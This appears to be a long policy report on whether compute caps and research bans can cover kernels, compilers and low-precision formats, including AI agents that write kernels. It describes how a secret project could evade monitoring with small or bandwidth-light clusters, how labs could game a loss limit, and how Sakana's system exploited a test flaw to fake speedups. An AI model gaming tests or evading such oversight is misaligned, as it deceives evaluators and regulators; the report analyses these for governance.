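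Better learning methods would be a problem for both limits. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. Its run of 1.6 × 10²³ operations would be well below the prohibition, though still subject to approval and monitoring. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that many operations in about nine months in 16 bits at 40% utilization, or about three months in 8 bits at 60%. Memory might be the obstacle, since 16 H100s with 80 GB each can hold about 80 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, but the draft's measure of cluster size doesn't include memory.

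A secret project could also combine several small clusters. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. Local-update methods such as DiLoCo can work with far less bandwidth. Four separate sites of 16 chips, training in 8 bits at 60% utilization, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five months, plus any extra training the method requires. This would be illegal because the sites were working together, but neither location nor bandwidth would reveal the cooperation to inspectors.

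### Limits on perplexity

Even a well-enforced cap on operations lets models improve through better learning methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far fewer. These models, some of which advanced the frontier, would have fallen below the threshold in the revoked US order.

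In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using the pretraining loss as a common measure instead. In Kaplan's summary, laboratories could each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes it as a plan for the whole industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits a week later, with safeguards in place before each step up.

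OpenAI's figures are in log-perplexity, another name for the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

Suppose laboratories agreed to stop training at a loss of 0.70. Better kernels, higher utilization and better learning methods would all help a developer reach 0.70 sooner and more cheaply, but none would permit a lower loss. For pretraining, the limit therefore works the same way whether or not systems work counts as algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz quotes a comment on compute efficiency that, for this reason, calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute."

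Low precision has an odd effect under a loss limit because it raises the loss. NVIDIA's 4-bit model had a loss about 1.5% higher than the 8-bit version but similar scores on most tasks. At a loss of 0.76, that difference is about 0.011. OpenAI took half a year to make that much progress before 2026, and less than a month at the 2026 pace. A developer who trained in 4 bits could therefore stay within a loss limit with a model that is slightly better at tasks than you would expect from its loss.

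Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. He values loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most important being that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's overall capability score:

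| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argues that a laboratory could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The 4-bit example shows that this can happen without intent to cheat, though the effect there is small. He worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

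In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity, capability scores rise 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same were true of the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same is true of them, especially if the limit made reinforcement learning and longer reasoning the only ways to improve.

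Systems work would still matter a great deal under such a limit. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, and Gundlach mentioned that its utilization is still poor. Faster kernels for this step would let a company do more reinforcement learning on the same chips while its pretraining loss stayed at the limit. The table's 1× for measured capability therefore holds only if the measurement covers all training.

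Kaplan's alternative would come closer to that. He suggests tracking, in addition to the loss, the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. An accurate capability score would include the gains from kernels, number formats, learning methods and reinforcement learning. But it is open to MIRI's objection that the dangerous model may already exist when somebody measures it. By contrast, a developer can forecast the loss from smaller runs, and can check it during pretraining and stop. MIRI's *Considerations* warns that such forecasts assume unchanged algorithms and data, and that a loss figure means little until somebody connects it to what models can do.

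## Uses of kernel, compiler and numerical research outside machine learning

A restriction on research into kernels, compilers or number formats could affect physicists, engineers and weather forecasters, who use the same chips as AI developers and often the same software, whereas a cap on training affects only people who train large models. How easily the AI research can be separated from research for other uses depends on the kind of work.

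### Matrix and Fourier libraries

Scientists generally call a library to multiply matrices. On NVIDIA's chips that library is usually cuBLAS, which AI programs call too. Many simulations in chemistry and materials science spend most of their time on such multiplications, according to NVIDIA (2026). These simulations use a 64-bit format, FP64, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. AI training rarely needs more than 16 bits for its large multiplications, so scientific and AI programs mostly call different functions in the library.

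A Fourier transform splits a signal into the frequencies it contains. MRI scanners, audio codecs and mobile phones all depend on it (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Molecular simulations use Fourier transforms to calculate the electrical forces between distant atoms. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a model that uses Fourier transforms and matrix multiplications to switch back and forth between values on a grid and a sum of waves. Language models hardly use Fourier transforms, so a faster Fourier library does very little for AI training.

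Scientists also save time with shorter number formats. ECMWF moved its forecasts from 64 to 32 bits in 2021 and used some of the saved computing time to divide the atmosphere into more layers. On GPUs, the molecular simulation program Amber calculates forces in 32 bits and adds them up as 64-bit integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, which avoids the small differences that usually appear between repeated GPU training runs.

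Much of a weather model's work is updating each grid point from its neighbors, which takes only a few operations per byte fetched from memory. This work runs faster with fused kernels but not with fast matrix units.

### Solvers that correct a low-precision answer

Many engineering problems, such as finding the stresses in a bridge, require solving a large set of equations Ax = b. A mixed-precision solver finds a rough answer in a low-precision format, calculates in FP64 how far off it is, and then solves for a correction. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of two routes to 64-bit accuracy on AI hardware.

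A single equation shows how it works. Suppose the problem is 7x = 3 and the short format can store 1/7 only as 0.14.

| Step | x | Remaining error, 3 − 7x |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, 0.14 × 3 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Add 0.14 × 0.06 | 0.4284 | 0.0012 |
| Add 0.14 × 0.0012 | 0.428568 | 0.000024 |

The error shrinks 50-fold each time, even though the solver keeps using the same rough value for 1/7. With n equations, the low-precision part takes about 2n³/3 operations and each FP64 check takes about 2n². For 10,000 equations, each check takes about 1/3,300 as many operations as the low-precision part, so nearly all of the arithmetic can run on fast AI hardware. The method fails when the equations are nearly redundant, because the rough answer is too far off to improve.

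Training has no such check because nobody knows the right parameters in advance. The techniques that keep 4-bit training stable therefore have little in common with refinement, though both rely on fast low-precision multiplication.

Results also move from numerical mathematics into AI. *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (Sumner, 2026) describes Polar Express, a method that speeds up a matrix calculation the Muon optimizer performs at every step. Mathematicians had studied this calculation for decades before Muon existed.

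### The Ozaki scheme

The other route computes a 64-bit matrix product directly from low-precision multiplications. Ozaki and colleagues proposed the scheme in 2012, and it has become more useful as chip makers have prioritized AI. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, could do 16 matrix operations in FP16 for each one in FP64. The ratio is about 63 for the GB200 and 1,800 for the GB300, according to the specifications in Mukunoki (2025), *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*.

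The scheme has three steps:

1. Slice each number into short pieces.
2. Multiply every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other. The slices are short enough for the chip to do this without rounding.
3. Shift the results to their proper places and add them up.

Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers, and we want to compute 1234 × 4321 + 5607 × 2008, one entry of a matrix product. We split each number into its first two and last two digits. The first factors, (1234, 5607), become (12, 56) and (34, 7), and the second factors, (4321, 2008), become (43, 20) and (21, 8).

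| Slices | Calculation | Result | Place value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High × high | 12 × 43 + 56 × 20 | 1,636 | 10,000 |
| High × low | 12 × 21 + 56 × 8 | 700 | 100 |
| Low × high | 34 × 43 + 7 × 20 | 1,602 | 100 |
| Low × low | 34 × 21 + 7 × 8 | 770 | 1 |

The total is 16,360,000 + 70,000 + 160,200 + 770 = 16,590,970, which is exact.

The drawback is that the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of slices. Schwarz and colleagues avoided storing a sign in every 8-bit slice, so FP64 needs seven slices instead of eight. This reduces the number of multiplications from 36 to 28 when the program skips products too small to affect the answer. FP8 keeps only four significant binary digits, so Mukunoki's method needs 121 multiplications for most matrix sizes.

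A newer version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders instead of slices. Take the first row of the table, (12, 56) and (43, 20), and divide every number by 11, 13 and 17, keeping only the remainders:

| Divisor | Remainders of the two lists | Sum of products | Its remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (1, 1) and (10, 9) | 19 | 8 |
| 13 | (12, 4) and (4, 7) | 76 | 11 |
| 17 | (12, 5) and (9, 3) | 123 | 4 |

1,636 is the only number from 0 to 2,430 that leaves remainders of 8, 11 and 4 when divided by 11, 13 and 17. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the divisors share no factors and their product exceeds the largest possible answer. Each extra divisor adds a fixed number of multiplications, so the total grows in proportion to the number of divisors rather than its square. Matsuoka (2026), in *Ozaki 2.5*, counts 37 FP8 multiplications with 12 divisors, against Mukunoki's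 121. Matsuoka's model, which nobody has yet tested on a real kernel, predicts that calculating the remainders halves the speed for large matrices on NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

NVIDIA added Ozaki-II to cuBLAS in November 2026. These are its speedups over the chips' own FP64 arithmetic:

| Calculation | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9× | 5.5× |
| Quantum chemistry program, full FP64 | 1.4× | 2× |
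| Quantum chemistry program, mixed precision | 3.5× | 5× |
| Materials science program | 3.9× | 6.6× |

A year earlier, Schwarz and colleagues had reached a 2.3× speedup on the GB200 with slices. They measured a 13.2× speedup on the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation chip with very little FP64 hardware.

The accuracy of emulation depends on the data, because FP64 can hold enormous and tiny numbers in the same matrix, and covering its whole range with slices would take about 2,100 bits. The software by Schwarz and colleagues estimates how many bits each pair of matrices needs, and switches to ordinary FP64 if emulation wouldn't be safe or fast enough. The checks add less than 10% to the running time, and the results were as accurate as FP64 on tests designed to expose errors. Switching to FP64 is a poor option on a chip like the GB300, which has hardly any FP64 hardware.

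AMD argues that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). AMD has an interest in playing the scheme down because it sells a competing chip with fast FP64 hardware, but its objection is plausible. The slices take up memory, and the scheme doesn't help with calculations that aren't matrix multiplications, such as the grid updates in a weather model.

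The Ozaki scheme is hard to separate from AI at the lowest level. A chemist who needs FP64 and a company that trains in FP8 may both depend on the same FP8 multiplication kernel, and the chemist also has to adapt to hardware changes driven by the AI market. The GB300 multiplies 8-bit integers only a thirtieth as fast as FP8 numbers, so researchers who had built the scheme on integers needed an FP8 version. In 2025, Mukunoki considered FP4 too small to be practical, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the scheme to it.

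### Shared compilers

LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts, underlies compilers for C++, Rust, Swift and Julia, and NVIDIA's compiler for CUDA. Each language has its own front end, which translates a program into a common intermediate code. A series of passes then improves this code, and a back end turns it into instructions for a particular chip.

MLIR, which began at Google and joined the LLVM project in 2019, lets engineers define several kinds of intermediate code, such as one for matrix operations and another for loops. Triton uses MLIR to compile AI kernels. LLVM's Fortran compiler also uses it, and many weather and physics programs are written in Fortran.

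A single compiler pass can serve all of these programs. Suppose a loop multiplies each of a million numbers by a ÷ b. If a and b don't change inside the loop, a pass called loop-invariant code motion moves the division before the loop, so the program divides once instead of a million times. The pass has to check only that the division has no side effects and that its inputs stay the same. It works equally well on temperatures and on model parameters, and an engineer who improved it couldn't withhold the benefit from AI without adding a test for the program's purpose.

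Such general passes probably contribute little to training speed, because training spends most of its time using matrix units or waiting for data. The passes that matter more for AI are more specialized, such as those that arrange data for one chip's matrix units or detect an attention calculation and replace it with a fused kernel.

### Faster Fourier transforms and multiplication

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. Recht (2026) recounts in *Galactus the Devourer* that in 1965, before this convention was established, the mathematician Jack Edmonds had a fast algorithm but no accepted definition of "efficient", so he called it "good". By the growth-rate standard, FlashAttention is not an advance, because its number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length.

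In autumn 2026, OpenAI published a series of AI-generated results that are advances by this standard:

| Problem | Best earlier growth rate | October 2026 | Later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of n numbers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | about n √(log n) |
| Multiplying two n-digit integers | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.0015) |
| Multiplying two n × n matrices | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal |

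The first two problems are related. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik (2026) works through 1,234 × 5,678. In long multiplication, the products of digits add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32 in successive columns, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. A Fourier transform gives the same column sums without multiplying every pair of digits. The previous record, set by Harvey and van der Hoeven in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, also relied on Fourier transforms.

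Although the October savings look tiny, Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the one for integers "gobsmackingly enormous" by the standards of the field, because earlier records had improved the growth rate by far less. Within a week, other people raised the saving in the exponent to about 0.0015, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. In November, OpenAI halved the exponent of the logarithm for Fourier transforms and proved that nobody can do substantially better in the standard model. In the same release, OpenAI settled a question about matrix multiplication that had been open since the late 1960s, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

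So far, these results have no known practical effect. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, says the October result has "absolutely no practical value, for now", and Vitalik says much the same of the integer algorithm, whose constant factors are too large at any realistic size. Even the November result has limited potential. Maier calculates that for a million samples, the logarithm multiplies the work by roughly 20 under the old growth rate and by roughly 4.5 under the new one. Ignoring constants, the best possible program would be only four or five times as fast. The theory also ignores the time spent moving data, which makes up most of the running time of real Fourier programs.

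The closest link to training is the Hadamard transform in NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe, which the November theorem also covers. But the recipe applies the transform to only 16 numbers at a time, where the same arithmetic gives at most a factor of two, and this step is already a small part of the work. The matrix result could matter far more. For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹, so a version with small constants would transform AI training and much of science, but no such version is known.

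### Work that serves almost only language models

FlashAttention-4, by contrast, has no use in a field like physics except for training neural networks. Its engineers designed it around the B200's ratio of matrix-operation throughput to exponential throughput. Some of its ideas are more general, such as subtracting the maximum before summing exponentials, which statisticians also do. But that idea is old and easy to reimplement, and most of the engineering effort went into scheduling attention on the B200.

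Mixture-of-experts kernels are only partly useful outside machine learning. Multiplying groups of unequal size is also useful for sparse matrices in science, but routing tokens to experts isn't. Recipes for 4-bit training use stochastic rounding, which climate researchers have also tested, but the choices of which layers to keep in BF16 and when to switch formats apply only to neural networks.

### From general to AI-specific

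This list runs from work that mostly benefits other users to work that mostly benefits developers of language models:

1. **Theory of Fourier transforms and integer multiplication.** It applies to every field that uses these operations, and language models hardly use them. The theory of matrix multiplication would rank lower if it led to a practical method.
2. **Fourier and FP64 matrix libraries, refinement solvers and the Ozaki scheme.** Their users need more precision than training does, or operations that training seldom uses.
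3. **General compiler passes.** They speed up nearly all software, AI included, and their code doesn't depend on the program's purpose.
4. **Low-precision matrix multiplication kernels.** AI is the main user, but refinement solvers and the Ozaki scheme depend on them, and the same kernel can serve both.
5. **Triton, torch.compile and similar compilers.** Engineers built them for neural networks, though scientists can use them for other calculations on arrays.
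6. **Mixture-of-experts kernels.** The multiplication of unequal groups has other uses, but the routing doesn't.
7. **Attention kernels for a particular chip.** Models of protein structure and images also use attention, so the benefit extends beyond language but not beyond neural networks.
8. **FP4 training recipes.** Their purpose is to keep the loss of a neural network low, and developers of large language models gain the most because they spend the most on training.

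## AI systems that write kernels and compilers

Coding agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results, now do much of the kernel work that specialists used to do by hand. The work suits them because a program can score it automatically, by checking the new kernel's output against that of a slower version, which usually exists, and timing both. Each test takes seconds or minutes, whereas testing a new optimizer or a 4-bit training recipe requires training a model.

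### One loop, step by step

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, describe an agent called KernelSeek, which they used to write attention kernels for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips. It works in a loop:

1. The agent starts from a correct but slow kernel, called the seed, and a list of test cases. The final lists had 182 cases per chip, covering different text lengths, number formats and kinds of attention.
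2. It writes a new version.
3. A separate program compiles the new version, runs every case, and compares the outputs with the seed's and with a 32-bit calculation. A single wrong case reduces the score to zero.
4. The program times the new kernel and the seed one after the other on the same GPU. The score is the geometric mean of the speedups, so a case that runs twice as fast cancels out one that takes twice as long.
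5. The agent measures where the time goes, picks a likely cause, and returns to step 2.
6. When the agent tries to stop, the program checks whether it has reached the goal. If it hasn't, the program sends it back to work, which happened 59 times.

In an early test with 26 cases, the Hopper kernel started at 1% of the speed of FlashAttention-3, the expert kernel for that chip. It reached 96% after 21 hours and 113% after 68 hours, about 27 of which were idle.

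People steered the agent with 162 messages over the whole project, while the agent ran about 11,500 commands and wrote all the code. Some of the messages made a large difference. While the agent was polishing the most common cases, somebody asked which cases were pulling down the average. The agent found that three attention sizes were still running on the slow seed, and fixing them took the kernel from 44% to 96% of FlashAttention-3's speed in four hours.

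Oliaro and colleagues had earlier built an agent that worked without any human messages. It had better tools and more documentation, but it got stuck at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3 and made no real progress in the last 98 of its 133 steps. The researchers ran each agent only once, and KernelSeek had a two-day head start, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the human questions helped. It does show that an agent working alone could still fail on a hard kernel in mid-2026.

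### Early results and false successes

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects which versions to build on. It achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main model, cutting the model's training time by 1%. It also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32%.

KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Stanford researchers released in 2025, tests whether models can replace ordinary PyTorch code with faster kernels. The best models at the time produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch on less than 20% of the tasks. METR soon got better results from similar models by letting them test and revise their kernels, and reported an average speedup of 1.8 times.

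The best-known false success came the same year. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Outside users found that some of the kernels weren't fast. The system had exploited a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. For example, a kernel could do almost no work and return memory that still held the right answer from the reference program. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its paper.

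A score can also mislead when nothing exploits the test, and Oliaro and colleagues document several cases from their own project:

- **Missing cases.** An early Hopper kernel passed all 40 tests. On a fuller set of 58 it failed six, and some outputs were wrong by a factor of more than 100.
- **Noise.** The agent that worked alone measured the same code 54 times and recorded one lucky result as an improvement.
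- **Convenient data.** The tests happened to store certain blocks next to each other in memory, and one Blackwell kernel was fast partly for that reason. Without that shortcut, its speed in two cases fell from 101% and 90% of FlashAttention-4's to 77% and 78%.

METR now uses software and human reviewers to look for exploited tests before it publishes a model's scores (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The need for reliable measurement now also limits how far these searches can grow. In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) ran more than a thousand kernel-writing agents at once and found that progress depended on how many reliable measurements the system could make, rather than on the number of agents.

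### Results in late 2026

By November 11, 2026, Dumoulin's agents had produced correct kernels for all 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark for the B200 GPU, and ranked first on three of its public leaderboards. The agents start with only the PyTorch definition of each problem. Google has released a similar system, MaxKernel, for its own chips. MaxKernel's versions of eight Google production kernels ran 2.32 times as fast as the human-written ones, according to Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), general coding agents used about 1.9 billion tokens to develop B200 kernels for sparse attention and mixture-of-experts models, and no human wrote or tuned any of the code.

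As with other systems work, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline:

| Agent | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| CompoundingKernel, 209 problems | The benchmark's reference code | 4.40× |
| MaxKernel, 8 production kernels | Human-written kernels | 2.32× |
| KernelSeek on Blackwell | FlashAttention-4 | 1.46× |
| KernelSeek on Blackwell | The fastest kernel available for each case | 1.07× |
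| KernelSeek on Hopper | FlashAttention-3 | 1.16× |
| KernelSeek on Hopper | The fastest kernel available for each case | 1.10× |

The agent's kernels were 7 to 10% faster than the best existing attention kernels, but on Blackwell they were slower in about half the cases.

Agents may also take over part of the compiler's job. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, study whether a language model can replace the part of Triton's compiler that optimizes code for a particular chip. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, asks whether AI developers will still need compilers. He quotes the developers of the TVM compiler, who think they will, because a small, stable compiler saves agents from rebuilding the same tools for every kernel and lets them choose the optimizations. If agents work this way, the compiler may change little while the programs it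 produces keep getting faster.

Broader tests are consistent with these results. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

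In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot, but it measured the running time of a whole training program, which is more relevant to training costs than the speed of one kernel.

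Results inside the companies are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed on 75% of tasks that involved complex inference code, the software that runs trained models. Kernels are part of such software, but a benchmark kernel comes with a test and a clear definition, which changes to a company's serving software often lack. This may explain much of the gap.

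In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic estimates how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5-fold from the Claude Opus 5.5 card. In an outside assessment in November, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Neither estimate separates kernels from other research.

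### Launch overhead and kernel time

Part of KernelSeek's speedup comes from reducing launch overhead, not from calculating attention faster. Launch overhead is the time a program on the CPU takes to choose a kernel, prepare its inputs and send it to the GPU. This time is about the same for small and large calculations, so it makes up a larger share of the total for small ones.

At one stage the agent's Blackwell kernel seemed stuck at 78% of FlashAttention-4's speed, although it already spent less time on the GPU than FlashAttention-4 did. The agent had been copying data back to the CPU before each call, and Oliaro and colleagues reported that one such copy took 38 microseconds. Removing the copy makes a call 1.6 times as fast if the GPU's own work takes 60 microseconds, but less than 1% faster if that work takes 5,000 microseconds.

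The project's largest speedups, 4.5- to 9.9-fold, came from six Blackwell cases that FlashAttention-4 runs slowly. Another group of large gains came from lower launch overhead. In very short Blackwell calculations, the agent's version was twice as fast as FlashAttention-4, but nearly all of the difference came from FlashAttention-4's launch code. The two kernels took about the same time on the GPU.

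In pretraining, the model mostly processes long texts all at once. The agent's kernels were slower than the experts' at this, reaching 88 to 92% of FlashAttention-4's speed on Blackwell and about 92% of FlashAttention-3's on Hopper with the usual settings. They also lack the backward pass that training requires, so a developer who wanted cheaper pretraining would have no reason to use them. They did better at generating text one token at a time, where they ran 1.01 to 1.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on cases from real models, which could help with reinforcement learning.

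### From a faster kernel to a cheaper run

Even a kernel that does help training speeds up only its own share of the run. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

If a kernel takes 20% of a run's time and becomes twice as fast, the run takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 90% of its original time. The run from the earlier cost example would cost $450,000 instead of $500,000. It would still use 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and utilization would rise from 40% to 44%.

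| Kernel's share of the time | Kernel speedup | Time left | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23× | 99% | $495,000 |
| 20% | 2× | 90% | $450,000 |
| 20% | 10× | 82% | $410,000 |
| 20% | Unlimited | 80% | $400,000 |
| 60% | 1.1× | 95% | $473,000 |

The first row roughly reproduces AlphaEvolve's result. A kernel that got 23% faster and saved 1% of Gemini's training time must have taken about 5% of that time. The last row shows that a modest gain on the main matrix multiplications can save several times as much. The formula also assumes that the kernel's running time doesn't overlap with other delays. If the chips would have been waiting for data from the network anyway, a faster kernel saves less.

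Speedups shrink in the same way when kernels are tested in real software. In FastKernels, a benchmark that Oliaro and several of the same colleagues built, agents wrote kernels that ran several times as fast as the originals. Installing those kernels in the production programs they were meant for made the whole program at most 1.25 times as fast.

Automation has made systems work much cheaper and quicker, but it hasn't removed the limits on what that work can achieve. Expert teams need months to write the best kernels for a new chip, while the KernelSeek project produced kernels for two generations of chips in about seven weeks. The agent that worked alone failed after spending $660 on model calls. Even a search that cost a hundred times as much, $66,000, would be worthwhile if it cut the cost of a $1 million training run by 10%, or $100,000.

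AI agents can also adapt software to new chips. If a restriction stopped engineers from doing this work but allowed agents to continue, old software might never fall far behind the hardware.

### Restricted research without researchers

Proposals for research restrictions mostly assume that a person or team decides to investigate something. Suppose a company may serve existing models to customers but may not research more efficient training. It asks a coding agent to reduce its electricity bill. The agent notices that 8-bit matrix multiplication runs slowly on some new chips and writes a faster kernel, which would also speed up training. Nobody at the company planned a research project or hired a kernel engineer, so a regulator who reviews research plans would have nothing to examine, and the company itself may not know that it has broken the rule.

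A second difficulty is that a permitted model can be used to do restricted research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that companies such as OpenAI could keep serving existing models under an agreement like MIRI's. But existing models already write kernels about as good as the best human ones, at least with some guidance, so kernels could keep improving even if models stayed at their present level. Scher observes that restricted research has so far needed both experts and chips. Once models can do the experts' work, it will need only chips.

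Kernel research doesn't need many chips. The KernelSeek team developed its Hopper kernel on one machine with eight H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as H100s. Under the MIRI draft, that machine would count as 8 H100-equivalents, half the 16 at which monitoring begins. The language model ran elsewhere, as a commercial service whose provider could have seen the work. Using an open-weight model would remove that check. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and that small ones, which run on consumer hardware, are especially hard to detect.

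Developers can also make gains without publishing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted information may or may not include kernels. Either way, a regulator would learn little from published papers about what the leading companies have achieved. A ban on sharing faster kernels would also have less effect than it once would have, because a developer with a capable model and the right chip can have the work done again. Dumoulin's agents reached the top of the leaderboards without seeing anyone else's kernels.

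Scher discusses two general answers. One is to limit which models may run, for example by letting chips run only models on an approved list. To get on the list, a model might have to refuse restricted research or fail tests of its ability to do it. An agreement could also keep models with that ability from being built, and Scher gives the example of capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, since a different prompt or extra training may bring it out. Chips would also need a reliable way to prove which model they are running. Any good coding model can learn to speed up a program by measuring it, so a list strict enough to stop kernel work would probably exclude the models that ordinary programmers use.

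The other answer is to monitor what people ask models to do and what the models produce. AI companies already run classifiers to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily extend them to catch AI research. Proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. Users could disguise their requests, and the method works only on chips that inspectors know about. Unlike human researchers, agents leave a detailed record of their work. Oliaro and colleagues released the complete logs of their project, which an inspector could use to trace how each kernel was developed. Scher adds that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

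Kernel work is hard for such a classifier to judge, because a request for faster FP8 multiplication looks the same whether it comes from a chemist using the Ozaki scheme or a company preparing a training run. The monitoring software could prompt users for their purpose, but they could lie. Attention kernels and 4-bit training recipes are easier to recognize. Even for those, someone has to specify whether code that makes a permitted model cheaper to run counts as restricted research if it would also make training cheaper.

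## Whether a legal definition can reach systems engineering

Several published drafts of a ban define restricted research, but their definitions differ on systems work. A treaty draft that accompanied a 2025 book covers almost any gain in efficiency, while a closely related draft that MIRI published in November 2025 covers only dramatic gains.

### How the drafts define the research

The oldest definition is among the broadest. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI methods that either raises capabilities or reduces the "computational resources, data, time, or cost" of developing advanced AI. The second part covers progress in cost efficiency, including faster software. The treaty's main articles don't ban such improvements, but the parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap of 10²⁴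 operations, since better methods will make any fixed cap too permissive. A faster kernel would give them little reason to lower the cap, because a dangerous model would still need just as many operations.

The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a full draft treaty. Article VIII restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models if they would raise capabilities or the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Article II lists these methods, including architectures, optimizers, data curation and parallelism strategies. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention kernels, compilers or number formats. It leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

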